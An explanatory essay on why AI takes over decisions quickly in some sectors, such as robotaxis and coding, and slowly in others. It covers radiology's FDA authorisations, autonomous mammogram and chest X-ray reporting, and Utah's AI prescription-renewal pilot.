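# Why AI is deployed quickly in some sectors and slowly in others

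## What does it mean to deploy AI, and what might set the pace?

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, still read almost every scan that hospitals take, and breast-screening programmes across Europe have each mammogram read twice, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Meanwhile, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, offers driverless taxis to the public in 14 American cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

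A mistake in either job can kill someone, so the stakes alone cannot explain why artificial intelligence (AI) does one of them alone and mostly assists with the other. Deployment is uneven in the rest of the economy too. Programmers let AI write and test a lot of software, while banks and law firms use similar models but keep people in charge of most decisions. One explanation is that four features of the work set the pace: how much harm an error does, whether a person can catch it, who bears the harm, and how soon the error becomes apparent. Other explanations include weak products, lack of payment, old computers, licensing law, and the time organisations need to rearrange themselves. These explanations are hard to compare because people use "deployment" to mean at least three different things.

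### Authorisation, adoption and delegation

*Authorisation* is legal permission to sell or operate a system. The best-known count comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists products "authorized for marketing in the United States". The list has more than 1,600 entries (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). An entry means that the manufacturer met the FDA's requirements before sale, but it does not show that any hospital has bought the product or that any doctor has used it.

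Some announcements concern an even earlier stage. In June 2026 Aidoc, which makes imaging software, announced that the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to First Read, its tool that drafts preliminary report text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives Aidoc a faster review but not permission to sell the tool.

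*Adoption* is the use of AI in real work. It has a breadth (how many people or organisations use a system) and a depth (the share of their cases they use it for), and the two can differ widely. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on why AI's economic effects may take decades, discusses a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use made up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The 40% figure alone would have been a very poor guide to how much work had changed. Both numbers have presumably risen since.

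*Delegation* means letting a system's output take effect without a person approving that case first. For example, nobody approves a Waymo car's left turn before the car makes it. Delegation is harder to observe than a permit or a purchase, because an approval step can exist in the settings and be missing in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses a five-tier scale on which a deployment with human approval counts as tier T2 only if the approval log shows that the approvals are substantive. If the log shows people accepting everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, one tier more autonomous, whatever the software's settings. This seems right, since a person who approves everything unread has handed over the decision.

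People can delegate more work to an AI tool and still monitor it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied how people use its programming tool, Claude Code. New users let the tool run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the tool and stepping in, though interruption rates do not measure how closely anyone was watching.

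Authorisation, adoption and delegation can move at very different speeds. Suppose a country's regulator permits the sale of thirty programs that check X-rays for broken wrists. Two in three hospitals buy one and run it on a quarter of their wrist X-rays, but a radiologist still reads every X-ray and signs every report. That country has been fast on authorisation and middling on adoption, and it has delegated nothing. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.5 million Waymo rides in California in September 2026. Comparing that total with the FDA's list of authorised AI devices means comparing delegated journeys in one sector with permissions in another.

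British finance came close to the invented country in 2024. That year 75% of firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority used AI, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). In the same survey, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and fully autonomous decisions in only 2%, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two regulators are now gathering new figures, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, cited by CIO Dive, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. This doesn't show that delegation rose sharply in two years, because the British automation figures are shares of uses and the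 newer ones are shares of firms. A firm that lets one agent do one minor task unsupervised might be counted in the 93%.

### Agents and operating domains

Anthropic defines an *AI agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In ordinary use, the term also implies a task with many steps. A program that scores a scan produces one number, which a doctor can check or ignore. An agent fixing a software bug reads files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again, so an early error can affect every later step. Delegating to an agent therefore means trusting a series of actions, most of which nobody will check individually.

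How much an agent can do is separate from how much people let it do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reserves "capability" for performance on tests and "autonomy" for how far an agent acts independently of its user. The same model can have very different autonomy in two firms.

The *operating domain* is the set of stated conditions in which a system may act, such as places, weather, types of patient, and image quality. The idea comes from driving, where engineers grade automation by levels. At the level just below full autonomy, a vehicle does all the driving, but only in certain circumstances. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel applied the same scale to AI agents, as the compendium describes. Waymo's cars drive themselves inside mapped boundaries, and the company expands by moving the boundaries outward. In October 2026 it was adding nearly 250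 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Medical AI can also have an operating domain, defined by the patient's images rather than a map. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that its software had received European CE certification to report a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The certification covers only exams that the software classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads every other exam, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. How much a sector has delegated therefore depends on both the share of the task and the width of the domain. A robotaxi company delegates all of the driving within a narrow area, while a programmer who approves each edit delegates very little at a time but can do so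 on almost any program.

### Four features of the work

*Error tolerance* depends on how much harm an uncaught error does and how easily someone can undo it. Writing the wrong date in a private diary causes a little embarrassment. Printing it on two hundred wedding invitations is worse, and nobody can recall the invitations once they are posted. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the system's design, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. For example, requiring a manager's approval makes a mistaken payment less likely but doesn't make the money easier to recover.

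Agents have so far worked mostly where mistakes do little harm. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions on Anthropic's platform, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's own model classified each action separately, so the 0.8% would not include a series of steps that look harmless individually but cause harm together.

A *human backstop* is a person who can catch or correct an error before it does harm, or soon after. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is a human backstop, but a passenger in the back seat is not, even if the passenger is the better driver, because a backstop needs the means and the time to act on a mistake as well as the ability to see it.

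*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm, and the question of who has that duty. If a plumber floods a kitchen, the plumber or the plumber's insurer pays, but if the owner floods it with a borrowed wrench, the owner pays, even if the damage is the same. People who know this may call a plumber for a job they could have done themselves.

*Feedback delay* is the time between an action and reliable evidence that it was right or wrong. A cook who oversalts the soup finds out at the next taste, but someone who picks a poor pension fund may not find out for thirty years, and even then can hardly tell a bad choice from bad luck. Short delays let people fix faults quickly and let a system build a track record that others can inspect.

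Errors that do little damage, quick feedback and a settled answer about who pays for mistakes should all make people more willing to delegate to AI. The effect of a human backstop is harder to predict. A radiologist who checks every result makes it safe for a hospital to adopt an imperfect tool, so a good backstop should speed adoption. But the hospital is then already paying the radiologist, so it gains much less from letting the tool act alone. A backstop could therefore plausibly speed adoption and slow delegation. A taxi firm is in nearly the opposite position, because it saves the driver's wage only when the car runs without a driver.

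### Rival explanations

AI may perform worse at work than in tests. The Knight essay gives the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its maker, the hospital records software company Epic, checked it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant somebody already suspected the illness. Nobody knows how common such failures are among authorised AI medical devices, because few researchers have looked. Lunde (2026) reviewed 1,357 of them in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* and found studies of results such as deaths or readmissions for only three.

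A tool may also earn too low a return, or nobody may be willing to pay for it. By mid-2024, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had set a payment for only about ten AI devices, according to trade reporting quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

Old computer systems can keep a capable model from the information it needs. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, who described documents scattered over separate systems, in-house programming languages that models handle badly, and confidentiality rules that forced firms onto smaller local models. Only one of the companies ran several agents together in live work. It had a single cloud platform and little old software, which fits the explanation, although one company is weak evidence.

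Licensing rules may reserve a task for a qualified person, however well a machine does it. A new technology may also raise productivity only after a slow reorganisation of work, as electricity did. The Knight essay draws on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

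Some of these rival explanations overlap with the four features, which will make it hard to test one against the other. Legislators write licensing rules partly because errors in medicine or aviation are deadly, so low error tolerance can slow a sector down through its rules. In aviation, for example, autopilots have been standard since the 1980s and can land an aircraft in poor visibility, yet airliners still have two pilots. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Forces That Shape AI's Uneven Progress* attributes this to passengers' wish for a human, the need for judgement, almost no tolerance for error and cautious regulation. The article predicts that cargo flights will lose their pilots sooner. That is plausible, but cargo flights differ from passenger flights in most of these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show which one matters.

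### Six sectors in late 2026

The evidence on how much each sector has delegated to AI is uneven, and software has the most detailed figures. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. These figures cover producing code, which is a separate step from releasing it. In interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, agents' output still went through human review, tests or other checks before it went further. The table's entry for customer service is a judgement not based on data, and its entry for law describes ordinary practice without a measured share.

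| Sector | Delegation reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Very little: a few narrow tasks, such as reporting clearly normal mammograms in Europe | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Driving | Complete inside mapped areas of 14 US cities; partial or none elsewhere | Compton; MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Software | High for the steps of writing code; low for deciding what to build and for releasing it unchecked | Anthropic; Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues |
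| Customer service | High for routine enquiries; low for the rest | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Law | Low: AI searches and drafts, and a lawyer answers for what goes out | Ordinary practice |
| Banking | Low in 2024, at 2% of uses in Britain; probably higher now | Bank of England; CIO Dive |

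## Why do radiologists still read the scans?

Radiology has more authorised AI devices than all other medical specialties together, yet doctors still read nearly every scan. Part of the reason is that almost all of these authorisations are for software that helps a doctor with a scan, so a hospital that buys it still needs the doctor. The software has also saved radiologists less time than expected from early tests, and few researchers have checked whether patients do better with it.

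### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA last updated its list of AI devices on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), its log of medical device announcements. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in that version. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, and for 135 of the 181 authorised in the first half of 2026. Radiology's share is still about 76%.

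The total is only a rough guide to the number of products on sale. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) notes that a new version of an old device may need a fresh authorisation and then appears as a second entry. The list can also miss devices, because the FDA finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and some makers may have used other words. Authorisations have still grown by any method of counting. IntuitionLabs gives 42 for the two decades up to 2015 and 335 for 2025 alone.

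Lee and Youn attribute radiology's lead in authorisations to its early switch to digital images, its large collections of labelled scans, and scanner manufacturers that could add software to machines they already sold. Radiology's share of authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

### The 510(k) route

About 96% of these devices reached the market by a route called 510(k), named after a section of the US law on food, drugs and cosmetics. The manufacturer chooses a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale, and shows that its own device has the same intended use. It must also show that the technology is the same or that the differences raise no new questions of safety and effectiveness. For an imaging tool, much of the evidence comes from running the software on scans for which the manufacturer has established the right answers. The FDA usually decides within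 90 days of review. The median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance, according to IntuitionLabs.

The manufacturer of the first device of its kind has no predicate to cite, but it can use a slower route called De Novo, in which the FDA sets conditions for the whole type of device. Later manufacturers can then cite that first device, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains for software that detects and diagnoses disease on scans. Devices in the highest risk class need full premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence for the device itself. Only about 0.4% of AI devices had taken that route by late 2023.

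The 510(k) route suits software that assists a doctor. Suppose a company has a program that marks possible rib fractures for a radiologist, and an older program already on sale does the same. The company has to show that its program marks fractures about as well, but not that hospitals using it treat patients better. The radiologist still reads the X-ray and can, in principle, catch the program's mistakes. If the company wanted the program to report X-rays without a radiologist, the intended use would change, the older program would no longer count as a predicate, and the company would have to pass the much harder test for tools that decide alone.

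The FDA doubts that radiologists catch most of the software's mistakes. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes imaging software, petitioned the agency to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions, arguing that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. The FDA refused in April 2026, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It said that a doctor looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy, the removal of tissue for testing. It also said that, for one type of software, it had put every submission over several years on hold, each time partly because of faults in the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers had already won clearance for similar software.

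This is a strong argument for checking tools before sale. It also weakens the assumption that makes 510(k) seem adequate, which is that radiologists will catch a tool's errors, because a radiologist may not recognise a false flag. The agency's refusal to exempt these devices may not be final, because its log lists another Federal Register notice on the exemption in September 2026.

### How many hospitals use the tools

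In the Royal College of Radiologists' workforce census, 75% of UK radiology departments reported using AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. The most common use, in 58% of departments, was to help identify features on scans. The responses suggest that AI had not reduced workload overall.

American hospital groups report even wider adoption. In a survey of 43 US health systems by researchers at Duke Health and elsewhere, 90% had at least partly deployed AI in imaging, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. Few reported much success with diagnostic tools, but 53% reported high success with AI for documentation, and all 43 were adopting software that drafts a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient. One plausible reason for the difference in success is that a doctor who was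 in the room can check a draft note quickly, while checking something AI flags on a scan may require another scan or a biopsy.

AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a third survey, this one of individual doctors. Of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, 47% had AI for detecting breast cancer, and respondents named cost most often as a barrier. Among doctors without the software, 59% expected it to reduce the number of women called back for more tests, while 35% of users said it had. The gap was wider for biopsies, where 36% of non-users expected a reduction and 9% of users reported one. These are different groups of doctors giving their impressions, so the survey doesn't show that users were disappointed. But if enthusiasts tend to buy first, users' hopes were presumably at least as high as those of non-users.

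None of the three surveys measured how many scans the software analysed, so they show that adoption in radiology is broad but not how heavily the software is used.

### Whether patients benefit

A 510(k) clearance does not show that patients benefit. The reviewers who found outcome studies for only three of 1,357 devices also searched a US trial register and a database of medical papers for trials of any kind. They could link only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. The 34 included three of the 1,059 radiology devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

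The search may have missed trials whose records do not name the product, and some tools, such as those that sharpen an image, would hardly affect death rates. An older study of manufacturers' submissions found much the same. Of 691 devices, 1.6% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes, according to IntuitionLabs. Neither study shows that the tools fail to help, but they do mean that a hospital deciding whether to trust one has little evidence beyond accuracy on stored scans, a kind of evidence radiologists have relied on before.

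### Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2018

In 1998 the FDA authorised software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). In trials, radiologists using the software had been more accurate than those without it. Medicare began paying for its use in 2001, and doctors received about $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, according to Deena Mousa's essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress.

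Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from about 200,000 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. After seven of the clinics adopted the software, their doctors did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Other researchers compared the software with double reading, in which a second clinician reads every film. The software did not raise the detection rate, and it led doctors to call back about 10% more women. Double reading found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

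A clinic could hardly have discovered this for itself. The 43 clinics averaged 10,000 mammograms each over the study period. If five in every thousand women had a detectable cancer, a clinic would have found about 50, and chance would typically move that number by about seven in either direction. A 10% improvement would have meant five more cancers, too few to distinguish from luck. The doctors would have seen the software mark some cancers correctly, which probably looked like evidence that it worked.

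The early trials misled people partly because doctors behave differently in tests. A study of 27 mammographers found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard set of films and their accuracy on real patients. Doctors may also read scans less carefully when the software marks nothing.

The software of the 1990s was primitive, so we can learn little from its failure about how accurate today's tools are, but more about how hospitals buy them. Doctors adopted a tool with no proven benefit once someone paid for it, which supports the view that payment sets the pace of adoption. Radiologists kept reading the scans, though, because Medicare was paying for a radiologist's reading with the software added.

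### Why the tools save little time

Most radiology tools look for a single finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections from X-rays). A radiologist still has to check for everything else. According to Works in Progress, about 60% of models in 2025 dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans that American radiologists read.

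The tools have since become broader. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a program that looks for ten findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including appendicitis and stones in the ureter (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). In November it cleared another that looks for nine findings, including a perforated bowel (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). It also cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*). The old complaint that each question needs its own model is therefore becoming outdated. But the two CT programs only help radiologists spot urgent cases, and radiologists still read the scans.

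A tool's accuracy may also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, whose equipment, record-keeping and patients differ from those in the training data, according to Works in Progress. Among models authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which leaves out many of the cases where a doctor would most like help. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image. A careful hospital therefore has to test each tool on its own scans before relying on it, which takes up time for the radiologists it is supposed to help.

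False alarms take time as well. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and that a program is right 90% of the time, both on scans with bleeding and on scans without. It flags 18 of the 20 bleeds and also 98 of the 980 clean scans, so about five in six flags are false. The radiologist has to rule out those 98 and still read the 884 unflagged scans, because two of them show bleeding. The program may be worth buying because it can move urgent cases to the front of the queue, which helps patients with bleeds but doesn't save the radiologist time.

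Tools that check for more conditions can produce more false alarms. If a program looks for ten conditions and wrongly flags each one on 5% of clean scans, about 40% of clean scans will get at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

Using AI to draft the report may save more time. In the British census, 24% of the departments that used AI this way said it reduced their workload, the highest figure for any use in radiology, but only 11% of departments did so. American companies are moving in this direction. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received a "breakthrough" designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Like Aidoc's designation in June, this does not allow the company to sell the software. As long as radiologists have to read the scan to check the draft, even a cleared tool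 would mainly save the time they spend on wording.

### Pay, vacancies and the rest of the job

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to Works in Progress. The average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was about a tenth. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists put the shortage at 2,300 radiologists.

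These figures show that AI had not reduced the demand for radiologists by 2025. It might still be able to, because nobody had yet let software read scans in place of radiologists on a large scale.

Another reason for the demand, according to Mousa's essay, is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study of radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and other duties. A reader commented below the essay that this figure understates the share for a typical radiologist. Much of the remaining time went on teaching and interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures, and many radiologists do neither. The study also counted meals and personal time as part of the day.

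The objection seems right, though the commenter offered no better measurement, and the true share of time spent reading strongly affects how much time AI could save. If software halved reading time, a radiologist who spends 36% of the day reading scans would save 18% of the day, while one who spends 60% would save 30%. Either saving would help a hospital with vacancies, but the hospital would still need radiologists.

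Hospitals might also use the time saved to scan more people, as they did after they replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year of the change. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Faster reading was only one cause of that rise, but the extra scans gave radiologists more work to fill the time they had saved.

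## Which medical decisions does AI make without a doctor?

By late 2026, only a few medical AI systems had permission to decide a case without a doctor reviewing it. One checks the eyes of people with diabetes, one reports normal chest X-rays, and one reports normal mammograms. Another, in Utah, renews prescriptions. There is a plan to let it act alone, but doctors were still approving every renewal in August 2026.

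### Diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the eye images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It can blind people who had noticed nothing wrong, so doctors advise regular eye exams, but many patients miss them. With IDx-DR, a member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs both retinas and the software gives a result. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route, which made it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web.

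If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient comes back for another test in 12 months. When the photographs are too poor to analyse, staff take them again or refer the patient. The FDA limited the first version to one model of camera and to people aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It also excluded pregnant women, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly, and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who need a specialist whatever the result.

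In the trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites that led to the authorisation, the software caught about 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. If a clinic tested 1,000 people and 100 of them had the disease, the software would refer about 87 of those 100, along with about 90 people without it, and wrongly clear about 13. The risk from a missed case is limited because the disease usually takes years to progress and the next test is a year away. Many of the patients tested would otherwise have had no eye exam.

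Clinics have used such software very little. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted American insurance claims for medical AI from 2018 to mid-2023 and found about 15,000 for autonomous analysis of retinal photographs, across all manufacturers. About 30 million Americans have a diabetes diagnosis, so even if every claim was for a different person, the software had tested about one in 2,000 of them. The count is now old and leaves out clinics that never billed for the test, but use was clearly still low five years after the FDA's decision. One likely reason is that a clinic has to buy the camera, train someone to use it and find time for the test in a short appointment, all for a modest payment per patient.

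### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for software called ChestLink, which allowed it to sell the software across the European Union. ChestLink checks a chest X-ray for 75 kinds of abnormality and issues a final report only when it rules out all of them with high confidence. A radiologist reads every other X-ray.

Oxipit planned for hospitals to introduce its software in steps. The software first runs on a hospital's old X-rays to show what share it could have cleared. It then drafts reports on new X-rays for radiologists to check, and finally reports alone. This is *staged autonomy*, in which a system is allowed to do more by itself as evidence from supervised use builds up.

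Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the ChestLink software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the software correctly held back 1,090 of them for a radiologist. The hospitals' radiologists had reported only 72% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, probably in part because they often leave out trivial findings. But the software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8% of the whole set.

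If software reported 8% of a hospital's X-rays on its own, the hospital would save less than 8% of its reading time, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read. A clinic that mostly X-rays healthy people, for example for job medicals, would gain more. The value of autonomous reporting therefore seems to depend at least as much on the mix of patients as on the quality of the software.

### Normal mammograms

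Organised breast screening is well suited to AI that reports normal exams without a doctor, because about 97% of the mammograms are normal. Vara's certificate, issued in September 2026, lets its software report clearly normal exams alone, but only in organised population screening. It doesn't cover follow-up exams or exams of women who have found a lump. The certificate puts the software in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four European risk classes.

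Software that clears exams on its own could save radiologists much more work than tools that only assist them. If a programme screens 1,000 women and two radiologists read each exam, they do 2,000 readings in total. Software that cleared 500 of the exams would eliminate 1,000 of those readings, even if two radiologists still read every remaining exam.

Vara credits the certification mainly to its monitoring system, ATMON, rather than to the accuracy of its model. ATMON sets and tracks each screening site's *operating point*, the threshold for counting an exam as clearly normal. A looser threshold clears more exams but misses more cancers. ATMON also tracks changes in the X-ray machines, daily performance signals, how many cancers the site finds and how many women it recalls for more tests. When these figures go outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every exam at the site. This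 *reversion* works here because the radiologists are still employed and read the harder exams every day.

Some of these signals appear much faster than others. A new X-ray machine, or a sudden jump in the share of exams cleared, should show up within days. Missed cancers are harder to spot because chance hides small changes in the count, as it did for clinics that used 1990s software. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds six cancers per 1,000, or 12 a month. If the software began to miss one cancer in ten, the site would have to screen enough women to expect about 400 cancers before it could clearly distinguish the shortfall from chance. That would take almost three years.

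Pooling data across sites makes it much easier to detect faults they share. Vara claims more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany in a press release, according to The Next Web, but over 150,000 on its newsletter page. Even at the lower figure, a fault shared by every site would stand out within about a month, though a fault at one unusual site could remain hidden for much longer.

The main evidence Vara cites for its software is PRAIM, a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. It covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and radiologists used the software on 260,739 of them. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. That difference would come to about 260 more cancers found among the women screened with the software.

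As The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested the software as support for double reading, so radiologists still looked at the exams and could disagree with it. Under the new certificate, nobody looks at an exam the software has cleared. PRAIM therefore shows what the software and radiologists can find together, but it is much weaker evidence of what the software would miss alone. The radiologists also chose when to use the software, so exams were not randomly assigned to the groups with and without AI. If they used it more often for exams that already looked suspicious, the group with AI would have contained more cancer from the start.

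A direct test would follow women whose mammograms nobody read and count the cancers that appeared before their next screening, normally two years later. No such study accompanied the announcement. The certificate may still be sound, since an independent assessor had to approve it. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately. Whether they may do so depends on national guidelines, some of which currently bar it.

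### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

In the other three cases a company certified a device, whereas Utah agreed not to enforce some of its own rules. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive regulations to let companies test AI under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, would use AI to renew prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic regards its system as medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think it is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for that permission (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

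The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI system to renew a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The drug must be on an approved list, which had 192 entries at the start, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

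A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor, which it must do if the case falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

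The agreement sets three stages of doctor review. For the first 250 patients, across all drugs, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals every month. The state can require changes or cancel the pilot at any time.

### How often the doctors agreed

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate in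 97% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of the system's decisions to pass a case on and considered the rest overly cautious.

For every 100 requests, the system recommended 72 renewals, of which the first doctor approved about 66. It did not recommend renewal for the other 28, and the doctors agreed in about 19 of those cases. The system and the first doctor agreed on about 85 requests, and in about nine of the 15 disagreements the system was more cautious than the doctor. The 91% is the best single figure for whether the system renews drugs it shouldn't, because the 97% counts a renewal as correct even when one of two doctors objected. The 99.2% in Doctronic's proposal to the state is the share of treatment plans that matched a doctor's in the company's earlier study of 500 urgent-care cases, which did not test renewals.

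The 9% gap doesn't mean that 9% of renewals were dangerous, because doctors also disagree with each other. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, and the company rated the possible harm from each disagreement as minor to moderate at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

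These results have a more basic weakness, which is that the reviewing doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about something important, the doctor could easily miss it too, and the two would agree. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in June that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe to act by itself. This seems right. A better test would have doctors interview some of the same patients from scratch, with their full records, and compare their decisions with the AI's.

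The sample is also small. If one patient in 1,000 would receive a dangerous renewal, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 patients included no such case. The agreement's samples of 250 and 1,000 are large enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones, so the monthly sampling in the third stage is important.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that a drug has stopped working. They said patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

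The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This addresses the fear of immediate harm but not the objection to the later stages, which are the purpose of the pilot.

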